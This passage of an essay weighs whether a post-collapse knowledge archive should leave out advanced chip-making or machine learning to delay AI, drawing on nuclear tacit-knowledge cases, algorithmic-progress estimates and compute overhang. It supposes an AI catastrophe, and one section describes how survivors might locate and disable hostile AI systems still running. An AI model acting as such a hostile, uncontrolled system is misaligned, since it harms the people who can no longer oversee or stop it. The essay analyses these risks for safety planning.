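On these figures, advanced AI needs far more powerful chips than the simple uses do. Nearly everything on the list of simple uses works with chips of the 1,000 nm generation or older. The first draft of the human genome, announced in 2000, came from computers whose chips were no more advanced than the Pentium 4. Matching one H100 would take more than 150,000 Pentium 4s, and making them work together would be a further difficulty. An archive could stop at 1,000 nm, or even at 180 nm, and keep most of what a recovering society would want.

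Mercury lamps are a natural place for an archive to stop its account of chip printing, because chips made with them would cover all the simple uses. A factory prints a chip by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, then etching away the areas the light has marked. Finer features need light with a shorter wavelength. Mercury lamps were good enough down to about 350 nm, which the industry reached in the mid-1990s. After that, manufacturers switched to ultraviolet lasers, then put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. For the most advanced chips, they now use extreme ultraviolet light, produced by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that do this.

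Cost already keeps most makers of older chips from producing the most advanced ones. Gwern cites a 2012 count of about 20 manufacturers able to make chips at 130 nm but only five at 22 or 20 nm. A new plant cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and in 2017 the head of the chip maker GlobalFoundries estimated that a 5 nm plant would cost $14–18 billion.

In October 2022, the United States tried to set a similar limit by restricting exports to China of equipment for making processors at roughly 14 nm and below. Yet by 2023, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7 nm chips for a Huawei phone. It had no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it used older laser machines and exposed each layer several times. Survivors could not do the same, because they would lack SMIC's skilled engineers, foreign equipment and the huge industry around it. But the case shows that the generation of equipment doesn't firmly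 limit what people can make with it.

There is also no sharp technical break between useful and dangerous chips. Each generation is made by repeating the same basic steps more precisely, so engineers who have mastered one are best prepared to attempt the next. MacKenzie describes Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, as a belief that came true partly because companies planned and invested around it. Even one sentence telling survivors that chips once held 80 billion transistors could similarly encourage them to work toward such chips.

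The danger also depends on training methods and the number of chips. AlexNet needed only two graphics cards made for games, though it was no threat to anyone. Better training methods let people build a given AI system with less computing, so a chip that seems too old to be dangerous today might not stay that way. A society can also make up for slow chips, up to a point, by building more of them.

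Stopping early also has drawbacks. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, which matters to people who have little of it. Gwern warns that regulation slowing chip progress would act like a price floor on processing, and would hurt small embedded processors and poorer countries. Survivors could lose cheap phones, detailed medical imaging and modern weather models. Still, an industrial society can be rebuilt without these, and people had good hospitals and long lives before 1990. Advanced chip-making appears to be among the least damaging of the omissions that might slow AI.

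### What machine learning would add

At first, survivors wouldn't miss machine learning. Clean water, vaccines and antibiotics would do far more for their health than any model, and people developed all three without machine learning. A learning program is useful only to people who have computers to run it on and examples to train it on.

AI can be useful without advanced chips. In the 1990s, American banks used a neural network to read handwritten amounts on cheques, on computers no better than the Pentium generation. A recovering society with similar computers could use small models to sort post, spot faults in machinery or predict demand for electricity. A model that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis could help clinics without a specialist. But the clinic needs an X-ray machine and a way to digitise the picture, and the model's makers need thousands of X-rays that doctors have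 already labelled.

The larger scientific benefits come later still. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which helps researchers understand diseases and look for drugs. Its developers trained it on around 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over roughly fifty years. Survivors who had the training method but not those structures would have to repeat much of the laboratory work. An archive could instead preserve the known and predicted structures without explaining how to build AlphaFold.

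The same distinction applies to language models, since using one requires the model file and a working computer but not a textbook on how to train it. AI's earliest benefit to a recovery might come from a trained model on a salvaged laptop, which a village medic could consult decades before anyone could make a new chip. Some of its answers would be wrong, and after an AI catastrophe people might reasonably refuse to use it.

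Survivors would therefore lose little in the early stages if an archive left out machine learning, and more as they approached our level of technology. The danger of including it would grow over much the same period. Survivors would mainly lose the small, fairly safe models that become useful before powerful ones are possible.

### Machines left running

Survivors of an AI catastrophe might need to know about computers at once, to find and disable any system still operating, whereas survivors of most other disasters could put off learning about computers until they were ready to make them. An archive that left this knowledge out to make later centuries safer could make the first years after an AI catastrophe more dangerous.

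Basic electronics would help a town check whether anything hostile was running nearby. Its people could look for unexplained power use, since a single server with eight AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as several houses. They could also look for radio signals from machines they thought they had disconnected. People who understood computing would know that pulling out a network cable doesn't isolate a device with a wireless link, and that switching off a computer doesn't erase its disk. They could inspect a suspect disk on a machine with no connections instead of plugging it into the town's only working network.

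Some knowledge of machine learning would also help. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. That fits on a memory card smaller than a fingernail, so nobody could hope to find every copy. But running the model at a useful speed takes powerful hardware. People who understood this would concentrate on finding and guarding that hardware, though they would also know that smaller models can run on ordinary laptops.

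Survivors with none of this knowledge could try to destroy every computer. They might find most of the computers near home, but they would lose hospital equipment, pumps and records, and they might not recognise the computers inside cars or electricity meters. They also couldn't stop a system running in another country.

How far this argument favours including AI depends on who survives. After a mild collapse, some people would already know how to secure a network, and a short reference guide might be enough. After a severe one, that knowledge could be much scarcer, but a hostile system would also have less electricity to use. Either way, most of the practical help comes from electronics and computing. A textbook on training models would add less, because even specialists today can't reliably tell what a model will do by examining its parameters. The need for it should also fade as batteries,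 disks and power supplies fail, whereas any danger from survivors building new AI would come later.

### What a chip factory knows that a book does not

It is doubtful that survivors could make chips from an archive's instructions, though this comparison has so far assumed they could use whatever it contained. Advanced chip plants are among the most complicated things people build. Gwern describes plants with more than 40 miles of pipes for ultrapure water, and an Intel site with 400,000 square feet of clean rooms, where filters keep out dust that would ruin a chip. One plant used 55 to 65 megawatts, enough for about 50,000 American homes.

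The number of steps adds to the difficulty. Suppose a simple chip takes 100 steps, an advanced one takes 1,000, and each step independently goes right 99.5% of the time. The share of chips that come out working would be

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61% for the simple chip, and 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7% for the advanced one.

To get back to 61%, the advanced plant would need each step to go right about 99.95% of the time. Real failures are not independent, but the calculation shows why small gaps in know-how matter much more in advanced plants. Under a policy called Copy Exactly, Intel duplicates a working plant's equipment and procedures in a new one, even where its engineers see no reason for a detail to matter. This suggests that its manuals don't contain everything important.

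The most thorough study of what happens when people have the documents but not the experience is about nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be uninvented. People who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports that the two researchers count knowledge as tacit if nobody has put it into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can.

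MacKenzie's book reprints the study, which begins with how badly physicists underestimated the work of building an atomic bomb. The first plan for Los Alamos allowed for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Apart from one important exception concerning plutonium, the physics turned out much as expected, and most of the extra work was practical engineering.

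Knowing how the American bomb was built saved later countries less time than one might expect. In 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of it. Soviet scientists decided to copy it but still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Their leader said the information hardly reduced the amount of experimental work. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. The British still took five years to build a bomb, and it was not quite the copy they had intended.

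The designers the two researchers interviewed thought a newcomer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful. One had tried to write everything he knew in a secret textbook and had given up. "It's too dynamic," he said. Some of the designers had a reason to exaggerate, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests and said they needed the tests to keep their judgment sharp. But MacKenzie notes that the minority who supported a ban also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered.

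Buying modern equipment didn't remove the problem either. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme began in the mid-1970s and bought furnaces, measuring instruments and computer programs from abroad. It still had no bomb by 1991, partly because Israel had bombed its reactor and partly because it lacked skilled people. Survivors who found an intact chip factory could be in a similar position, with machines built using a great deal of other people's knowledge but without the people who knew how to keep them running.

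### The case of Fogbank

Even the original makers can lose a process. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped, and in 2000 decided to make it again for the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditing office, found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the production plant, except for a small pilot facility.

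According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an article published by Los Alamos, staff then reconstructed the process from historical records and produced a material purer than the original. It didn't work as intended because the warhead depended on an impurity in the original, so they had to change the process to put the impurity back. The new process wasn't approved until 2008.

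GAO blames management for much of the trouble in remaking Fogbank, a popular example of lost knowledge. The agency responsible for Fogbank built its new plant a year late, made too little use of the pilot facility and put off developing a substitute. Of the $69 million that the problems cost, only $22 million went on fixing production, and the rest paid for the substitute and for keeping an assembly plant on standby. An analysis from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also concludes that poor planning mattered at least as much as the loss of trained staff. The agency did recover the process, and its officials later said, in answers the center published, that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original.

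For an archivist, the impurity is the most useful part of the story because nobody can write down a detail they don't know is important. The people remaking Fogbank discovered this one because they had laboratories, money and old samples to compare with the new material. Survivors trying to make a chip might have only the archive's instructions.

### How far the comparison carries over

Chip-makers can practise much more than bomb-makers can. A weapons laboratory could run only a limited number of nuclear tests, and each destroyed the device and most of the nearby instruments. A chip plant can make thousands of chips a week, test every one and change a step the next day. Gwern points to the experience curve, the tendency of products to become cheaper or better as their makers produce more of them. The builders of one early computer found that ordinary mass-produced vacuum tubes were often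 more reliable than expensive ones sold for long life. Survivors making simple chips could learn in the same way if they had enough customers to keep a plant busy, though a small society might not have enough.

The nuclear cases also understate the difficulty because the Soviet Union and Britain had universities, steelworks and power stations when they began, which survivors would have to rebuild first. But both countries had to produce their own plutonium, a huge task, so MacKenzie declines to estimate from their records how long the design work alone takes.

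He also gives three reasons not to rely too heavily on lost know-how, and each has a counterpart in chip-making. First, people who know that something is possible will persist after failures, and survivors would know that fast chips once existed. Second, people may learn the necessary skills in a related industry, as bomb-makers can from nuclear power. For chips, that could mean making solar cells or camera lenses. Third, a simpler version of the technology may be enough, and a society that wanted AI badly enough might accept a warehouse full of slow, wasteful chips.

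In his account, three of the four countries known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than it had. He suggests that tacit knowledge may matter most for a country's first weapon and less for the next. If chips were similar, an archive that helped survivors start a simple chip industry would already have helped them through the hardest part, and leaving out the chapters on more advanced chips would matter less. There is some reason to doubt that chips are similar, since each new generation has cost more and fewer companies have been able to make it.

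Tacit knowledge matters both to people who want to preserve a technology and to people who want to eliminate one. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that American weapons scientists were building an archive of their know-how because they feared that within 10 or 20 years the country would lose the ability to maintain its weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of such knowledge as one part of making disarmament last, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people. An archivist who leaves out a chapter has much less influence than a disarmament program, because the archivist cannot control the survivors' materials, institutions or attitudes.

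Dartnell's research shows how uneven technical documents can be. He downloaded about 10 gigabytes of material on simple technologies, much of it written for poor rural areas, and found around 80% of it useless and perhaps 5% "absolute gold dust". He also made glass from sand, seashells and soda ash so that he could describe the problems a beginner would meet. Archivists can test a glass recipe in a weekend, but none of them can test instructions for a 5 nm chip.

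The archivist's choice may matter little for advanced chip-making. A full written account might save readers some dead ends, but most of the obstacle would remain. Machine learning is at the other extreme, because readers can learn most of it from written material. Companies have unwritten tricks for keeping very large training runs stable, but students routinely learn to train small models from a textbook and some public code. Leaving out machine learning would therefore withhold more from readers than leaving out any other layer.

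| Layer | What it gives AI | What else depends on it | What survivors would lose without it | How well documents teach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and physics | The training procedure; the theory of transistors | Surveying, structures, generators, medical trials | Most engineering and much of medicine | Very well |
| Basic electronics | Switches, amplifiers and power supplies | Radio, X-rays, power converters, pacemakers | Long-distance communication and much of modern medicine and industry | Fairly well, with practice |
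| Computing | Machines that follow instructions, and programs for them | Weather forecasts, records, engineering design, repair of salvaged equipment, securing hostile systems | Little at first after a severe collapse; a great deal after a mild one or later in recovery | Well for programming, less well for building machines |
| Advanced chip-making | Enough speed to train large models | Cheap phones, detailed imaging, modern weather models, efficient use of electricity | Convenience and late-stage science, but few early necessities | Poorly |
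| Machine learning | The methods that turn data and compute into a capable model | Reading images and handwriting, protein research, recognising surviving AI systems | Almost nothing early; useful small models later | Very well for small models, less well for the largest |

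## How much time an omission would buy

Leaving out machine learning might not delay AI by much, even if it withholds the most from readers, because survivors might have to wait for something else that AI requires anyway. Suppose for now that no copy of the omitted knowledge survives elsewhere, so people can recover it only by working it out again.

### The critical path

Advanced AI needs both fast chips and methods for training models on them, so it can't arrive until the slower of the two is ready. Project planners call the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date the critical path. A builder who has to wait ten weeks for a roof loses nothing if the doors take eight. If survivors have enough computing power in year H and the methods in year M, they can build advanced AI in year

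max(H, M).

With machine learning in the archive, they have the methods from the start and can build it in year H. Leaving machine learning out therefore buys

max(0, M − H) years.

In a hypothetical timeline, survivors build their first programmable computers 90 years after the collapse and have enough fast chips for advanced AI after 150. They can do little to rediscover machine learning before year 90 because they have nothing to test their ideas on. If rediscovery then takes 40 years, they finish in year 130 but have to wait for the chips, so they build AI in year 150, as they would have with a complete archive. If rediscovery takes 80 years, they finish in year 170, and the omission has delayed AI by 20 years.

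Leaving out advanced chip-making delays H instead. Suppose it moves the chips from year 150 to year 170:

| What the archive leaves out | Chips ready | Methods ready | AI possible | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | From the start | 150 | None |
| Machine learning, if rediscovery takes 40 years | 150 | 130 | 150 | None |
| Machine learning, if rediscovery takes 80 years | 150 | 170 | 170 | 20 years |
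| Advanced chip-making | 170 | From the start | 170 | 20 years |
| Both, if rediscovery takes 80 years | 170 | 170 | 170 | 20 years |

In the last row, withholding two bodies of knowledge gains no more time than withholding one. The second omission helps only if survivors rediscover the other layer sooner than expected. The 20 years for chips may also be too high, because much of advanced chip-making is tacit knowledge that is hard to write down.

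The rest of the archive affects whether survivors would take longer to rebuild the chips or the machine learning methods. The first time, people took 77 years to get from ENIAC to the Nvidia H100, and they developed machine learning along the way. If an archive helped survivors make the same progress in hardware in 40 years but left them to rediscover machine learning at the old pace, they would have the chips long before the methods. Omitting machine learning therefore buys the most time when the chapters on computing and chips work well.

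### How long rebuilding takes

Nobody can give H a useful date. In research done in 2019 and 2020 under Dartnell's supervision, Luisa Rodriguez considered how long a society reduced to hunting and gathering would take to industrialise again. Her best-case guess was 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000 years.

She started from the roughly 10,000 years that separated the first farming from the British industrial revolution. If that was a typical wait, survivors should expect about the same. If Britain was lucky, they should expect about 90,000 years. She then estimated how much faster survivors would go because of what the old world had left behind:

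- natural resources and leftover equipment: 0.5 to 1.5 times as fast
- knowledge in surviving books: 1.1 to 2 times
- a healthier and faster-growing population: 1.1 to 3 times
- institutions, norms and values: 5 to 10 times
- any lasting aversion to technology: 0.9 to 1 times

Multiplying the low figures gives about 2.7, and multiplying the high ones gives 90. Dividing 10,000 years by each gives the best-case range. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, and she calls that estimate very speculative. Books at most double the pace, so even a very good archive might not bring H forward as much as its makers hope.

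Rodriguez published the draft more than two years later with a warning that parts of it were probably badly wrong. By then she thought long stagnation was more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder. One reader thought her timescales were too pessimistic and expected that, assuming billions survived, people would have technology from well into the twentieth century within ten years of most collapses.

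An archivist can judge the effect of omitting machine learning without knowing how long survivors would take to get back to farming and steam engines. If that took centuries, it would delay fast chips, but it would also delay the first computers, and with them any serious attempt to rediscover machine learning. The effect depends on whether survivors can work out machine learning in the time between their first computers and fast chips, and on how long that time is.

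### Discoveries people have made more than once

The history of backpropagation, the central procedure of machine learning, suggests that people rebuilding without the omitted knowledge could work it out themselves. Backpropagation is an efficient way to calculate the adjustments to all of a model's parameters at once. Engineers studying the control of aircraft and rockets used a close relative of it around 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method in 1970 in a thesis on rounding errors. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 Harvard thesis and saw its use for neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each rediscovered it in the 1980s, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made it famous.

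All of these people had calculus and access to a computer, and they knew little that an archive without machine learning would omit. Researchers took 16 years to get from Linnainmaa's thesis to the famous paper because few of them thought the method was worth having. Many had lost interest in neural networks after 1969, when a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described what simple perceptrons could not do. Survivors who knew that neural networks had once outperformed people would have a reason to persist.

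Public-key cryptography shows how long an idea can stay hidden when an organisation actively protects it. This kind of encryption lets people who have never shared a secret key send each other private messages. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out that it was possible in principle, but he couldn't find a mathematical function that would do it. In 1973, a new recruit, Clifford Cocks, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. GCHQ kept both results secret until 1997, but the secrecy had stopped mattering two decades earlier. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found Cocks's solution in 1977.

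GCHQ's secrecy therefore held for about six years for the idea and four for the solution, against people who had no hint that anyone had succeeded. The effect of a hint is less clear. Cocks knew what he was looking for and found it in one evening, but others at GCHQ had known the same thing for three years and found nothing. Survivors who know that AI is possible would have a better reason to look, but they would still need somebody with the right training.

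The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made more than once, by people working independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such discoveries, 179 of them made by two discoverers and the rest by three or more. Their list can't show what share of all discoveries are repeated, but Merton thought that many that seemed to have been made only once would have been repeated if the first publication had not stopped other people from continuing. The discoverers often read the same books and journals, which gave them a shared body of knowledge. Survivors would have a similar one if their archive contained mathematics, statistics and computing, so a single missing subject in an otherwise full archive would be among the easiest gaps to fill.

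Rodriguez also describes discouraging cases. People mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon and the Colosseum were still standing, and islanders in what is now Vanuatu lost the skill of building seaworthy canoes for generations. In both cases, people could see or remember that the thing was possible, but they lacked an organised effort to recover it, and perhaps enough demand to pay for one. A society capable of making computers would have engineers, universities or something like them, and customers, so backpropagation is a better guide to its prospects than Roman concrete.

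### The Nth Country Experiment

The closest thing to a controlled test of rediscovery took place in the 1960s at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The laboratory asked a few young physicists to design an atomic bomb using only public information, according to declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive (2025). Officials worried that an unknown "Nth country" would join the nuclear powers, and the experiment tested whether a country with limited resources could produce a credible design.

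David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid all classified material. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them that an idea was right. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. They had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They put the design through a hypothetical test in April 1967. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, later told them the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

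They had deliberately chosen the harder of two designs. A gun-type uranium bomb would have taken them much less time, but they found plutonium implosion more interesting and thought it had a better future. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) includes a critique by two colleagues, who pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

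The physicists credited part of their success to knowing that a bomb could be built, which the scientists at Los Alamos had not known. They also had twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Survivors who remembered AI and had an archive covering all the related subjects would start with both advantages. But when someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory had chosen carefully and these three were all in the top quarter of American physics doctorates.

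The experimenters also built nothing. *Weekly Document 8: Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on a nuclear secrecy blog, stresses that a paper design still leaves you far from producing the plutonium, shaping the explosives and assembling the device without killing yourself. The experimenters' report put the cost of a reactor and processing plants at about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run them. Survivors would likewise need far fewer resources to rediscover methods than to build the hardware.

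Machine learning is easier to rediscover in one respect, because anyone with a computer can train a small model and see at once whether it works. The physicists had no such check until the end, and they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Large AI models may also need testing at scale, since the benefits of some of the best methods appear only on big machines. Survivors could probably find the central procedures within a decade or two of having usable computers, but they might not find the full set of methods behind a modern model until they had better hardware.

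### How better methods save chips

We have so far treated H as a fixed date, but it also depends on the methods, since better methods would let survivors start with slower or fewer chips.

GPT-4 provides a usable yardstick. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Losing control of GPT-4 would not have caused a global catastrophe, and the leading models are now far ahead of it, so advanced AI might need more compute than this. Suppose survivors have chips that can do 1 trillion operations a second, roughly like the 2010 graphics card used for AlexNet. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so a chip that never pauses does about 3.15 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time. The training run would take

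(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (3.15 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 635,000 chip-years.

Survivors would need 635,000 such chips for a year, or half as many for two years. At about 250 watts each, 635,000 chips would draw roughly 160 megawatts, more than twice as much as the large chip plant Gwern describes.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a common estimate of threefold progress a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Three years of such progress would reduce the compute for GPT-4 by a factor of 3³, or 27, to

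635,000 ÷ 27 ≈ 23,500 chip-years.

The chips would then draw about 6 megawatts, which a small power station could supply. Real runs would need more chips than either figure, partly because an old graphics card can hold only a very small part of a large model in memory.

Preserving three more years of methods could therefore bring H forward, by an amount that depends on how quickly survivors' computing grows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, survivors would take nearly 13 years to make up a factor of 27. They could do it much faster if they also spent more every year. The compute used for notable AI models has recently grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and at that rate survivors would take a little over two years.

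This weakens the earlier conclusion that an omission is worthless if survivors rediscover machine learning quickly. Even if they worked it out before the chips were ready, their version might be cruder and need more chips to get the same result. The omission would then delay advanced AI by the time it took to make the extra chips.

### How fast methods have really improved

The figure of 27 depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers disagree about widely. The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over three years, the ends of that interval give factors of about 256 and 6. Based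 on this study alone, the yardstick run could therefore need between about 2,500 and 110,000 chip-years.

Later work mostly points to faster progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), could account for only about 2.1-fold a year up to 2023.

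| Estimate | Progress a year | Factor over three years | Chip-years left out of 635,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 9 | About 69,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3 | 27 | About 23,500 |
| Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 6 | 216 | About 2,900 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1,000 | 635 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 4,096 to 216,000 | 155 to 3 |

The last row would bring a model like GPT-4 within reach of a small workshop. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An archivist relying on a chip shortage to keep survivors safe would face the same problem.

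A good reason not to apply the higher figures to a recovery archive is that an archive of research papers, without models or prepared data, would pass on only part of the progress they measure. Epoch AI observes that a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier, although their designs aren't that different. Part of its explanation is that companies have learned to prepare much better training data. Companies also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took only 3% of the compute used to train that model. Survivors would need the larger model before they could do this.

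### Large machines gain more than small ones

The benefit of better methods also seems to depend on how much compute people have. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with modern improvements removed, separately and together, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding others from the literature brought the reduction to less than 100-fold for small models, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

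Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared two designs at different sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads a text one fragment after another. The newer one, the Transformer, relates the fragments to each other directly, and leading language models have been based on it since soon after its publication in 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to the compute of a notable 2023 model, the total gain from all the improvements they counted was about 3,360-fold.

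Two ideas account for about 1,300 of that 3,360: the Transformer and the rule that, as the compute budget grows, the model and its training text should grow in proportion. An archivist could leave out thousands of machine learning papers and still preserve much of their value by failing to remove those two ideas from a history of computing or an encyclopedia entry.

If survivors had only LSTMs when their chips became fast enough for Transformers, they would need up to 3,360 times more compute to match Transformers' performance. Closing that gap would take about 31 years if their compute grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, or about six if it grew by a factor of 4.1. This is a rough upper limit on how long cruder methods would delay them, because they would presumably improve on the LSTM in the meantime. The experiments behind the 3,360 estimate were also small, with Transformers of at most 29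 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that their results were extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute.

Survivors with weak computers might also try the right idea and drop it, because an improvement that helps only on large machines can look unimpressive on small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. However, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, concludes that capping researchers' compute would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He has rich countries in mind, and even the stricter caps that he thinks might slow progress would still allow a hundredth to a tenth of the compute companies used for their largest models in 2025, vastly more than survivors would have for most of a recovery.

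So the best methods would probably come back at about the same time as the chips, or somewhat later. They can't come much earlier because people need good hardware to recognise them, and once that hardware exists, little would stop people from finding them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes this research as moderate evidence that a policy of limiting algorithms without limiting compute would not work. If an archivist leaves out machine learning but includes advanced chip-making, a delay of a few years to a few decades looks more plausible than one of centuries, which does not look plausible.

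### Compute overhang

Leaving out AI methods but keeping instructions for making chips could also make AI arrive more suddenly. Survivors would go on building faster computers for games, engineering and weather forecasts while the methods were missing. This would create a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that people could use for AI as soon as they learned how.

The delay that the archivist wanted also creates the overhang. Omitting machine learning delays AI only if the chips are ready first, and the chips keep improving during the delay. If the amount of computing that the same money buys grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, survivors would have about 190 times as much as they needed at the start after a 20-year delay, and about 2,600 times as much after 30 years. They might then go from weak AI to dangerous AI in a few years, with no experience of the systems in between.

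Christiano describes a similar "whiplash effect" in his interview with Wiblin and Harris. If people make little progress in AI now and invest heavily only once it can clearly replace a lot of human labour, he expects a burst of progress as the money arrives. He was talking about late investment rather than missing knowledge, but survivors who discovered the methods late would have the same reason to invest in a hurry.

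AI has already had one surge of this kind. In the same interview, Wiblin cites an OpenAI analysis that found the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years. Cheaper chips could explain only a small part of that, since a 1.3-fold improvement each year comes to less than fivefold over six years. Most of the growth came from people buying more chips and learning to use them together, after AlexNet and other results convinced them it was worthwhile.

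Other technologies give less support to the idea that a technology can jump ahead after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for cases where this happened because something the technology depended on had kept improving, and found none. One reader replied on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that most technologies are held back by a lack of research into the technology itself. AI, the reader argued, may instead be held back by a lack of computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is working on AI.

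The usual reply to the overhang objection is that a pause would also slow the other inputs to AI progress. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause on AI would reduce investment in chips, chip factories and research, and discourage people from entering the field. A sharp jump would be more likely if the pause held back one input while the rest continued at full speed. A commenter on the essay answers that chips would keep improving anyway. If each generation were four times better, three new generations during a three-year pause would let the same money buy 64 times as much computing power.

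An archive that left out only machine learning would be close to the dangerous case, since it would withhold one input while helping survivors with the others. Some of the reply still applies, because survivors without AI would have no reason to build data centres full of chips designed for it, or to assemble trillions of words of text for training. Doing both after rediscovering the methods would take years. They would also rediscover the methods piece by piece, so people would probably see small models working before anyone could build a dangerous one. The overhang would be large if survivors already had many powerful general-purpose chips, as gamers did in 2012, and much smaller if they had only scattered office computers.

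Some people argue from hardware overhang that developers should advance AI as fast as possible, so that it always uses most of the available computing power and never jumps in capability. By that argument, an archive should include machine learning so that survivors develop it alongside their chips. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the argument because going faster doesn't help people who are still far from solving alignment. Survivors with no alignment research would be even further from solving it. But they would also find alignment hard to study without AI systems, and leaving machine learning out of the archive would delay those systems too.

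A faster transition may not be more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that pauses while its computing power keeps growing. After the pause, the company moves through each level of capability faster, so it spends less time exposed to that level's dangers. In the model, a pause that starts early enough lowers total risk, and a late one raises it. The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that moving twice as fast makes each month of progress only twice as dangerous. If the danger rises more steeply than that, catching up quickly could add to the risk. It probably would rise more steeply for survivors, because they would be facing every kind of failure for the first time and would need time to understand one before the next occurred.

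Withholding advanced chip-making would avoid the overhang. Survivors could experiment with small models on slow machines for decades, improving their methods while the hardware held them back. Christiano gives another reason for preferring compute as the main constraint. If building powerful AI takes a large share of the world's computers, few groups can attempt it, and they can watch one another and negotiate. After a long overhang, many groups might already own enough computers when somebody published the missing idea. But withholding the chip-making instructions might delay the hardware by only a few years, since survivors could hardly have followed them anyway, and the preserved methods would reduce the amount of hardware they needed.

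## Whether an omission could hold when other copies survive

An omission delays survivors only while they have no other source for the omitted knowledge. We have assumed so far that they have none, which is rarely realistic. A surviving copy is any book, disk, device, AI model or person outside the archive that still carries that knowledge. Survivors who find a copy and can understand it don't have to rediscover what it contains. The archivist therefore has to compare how long copies last with how long survivors would take to become able to use them.

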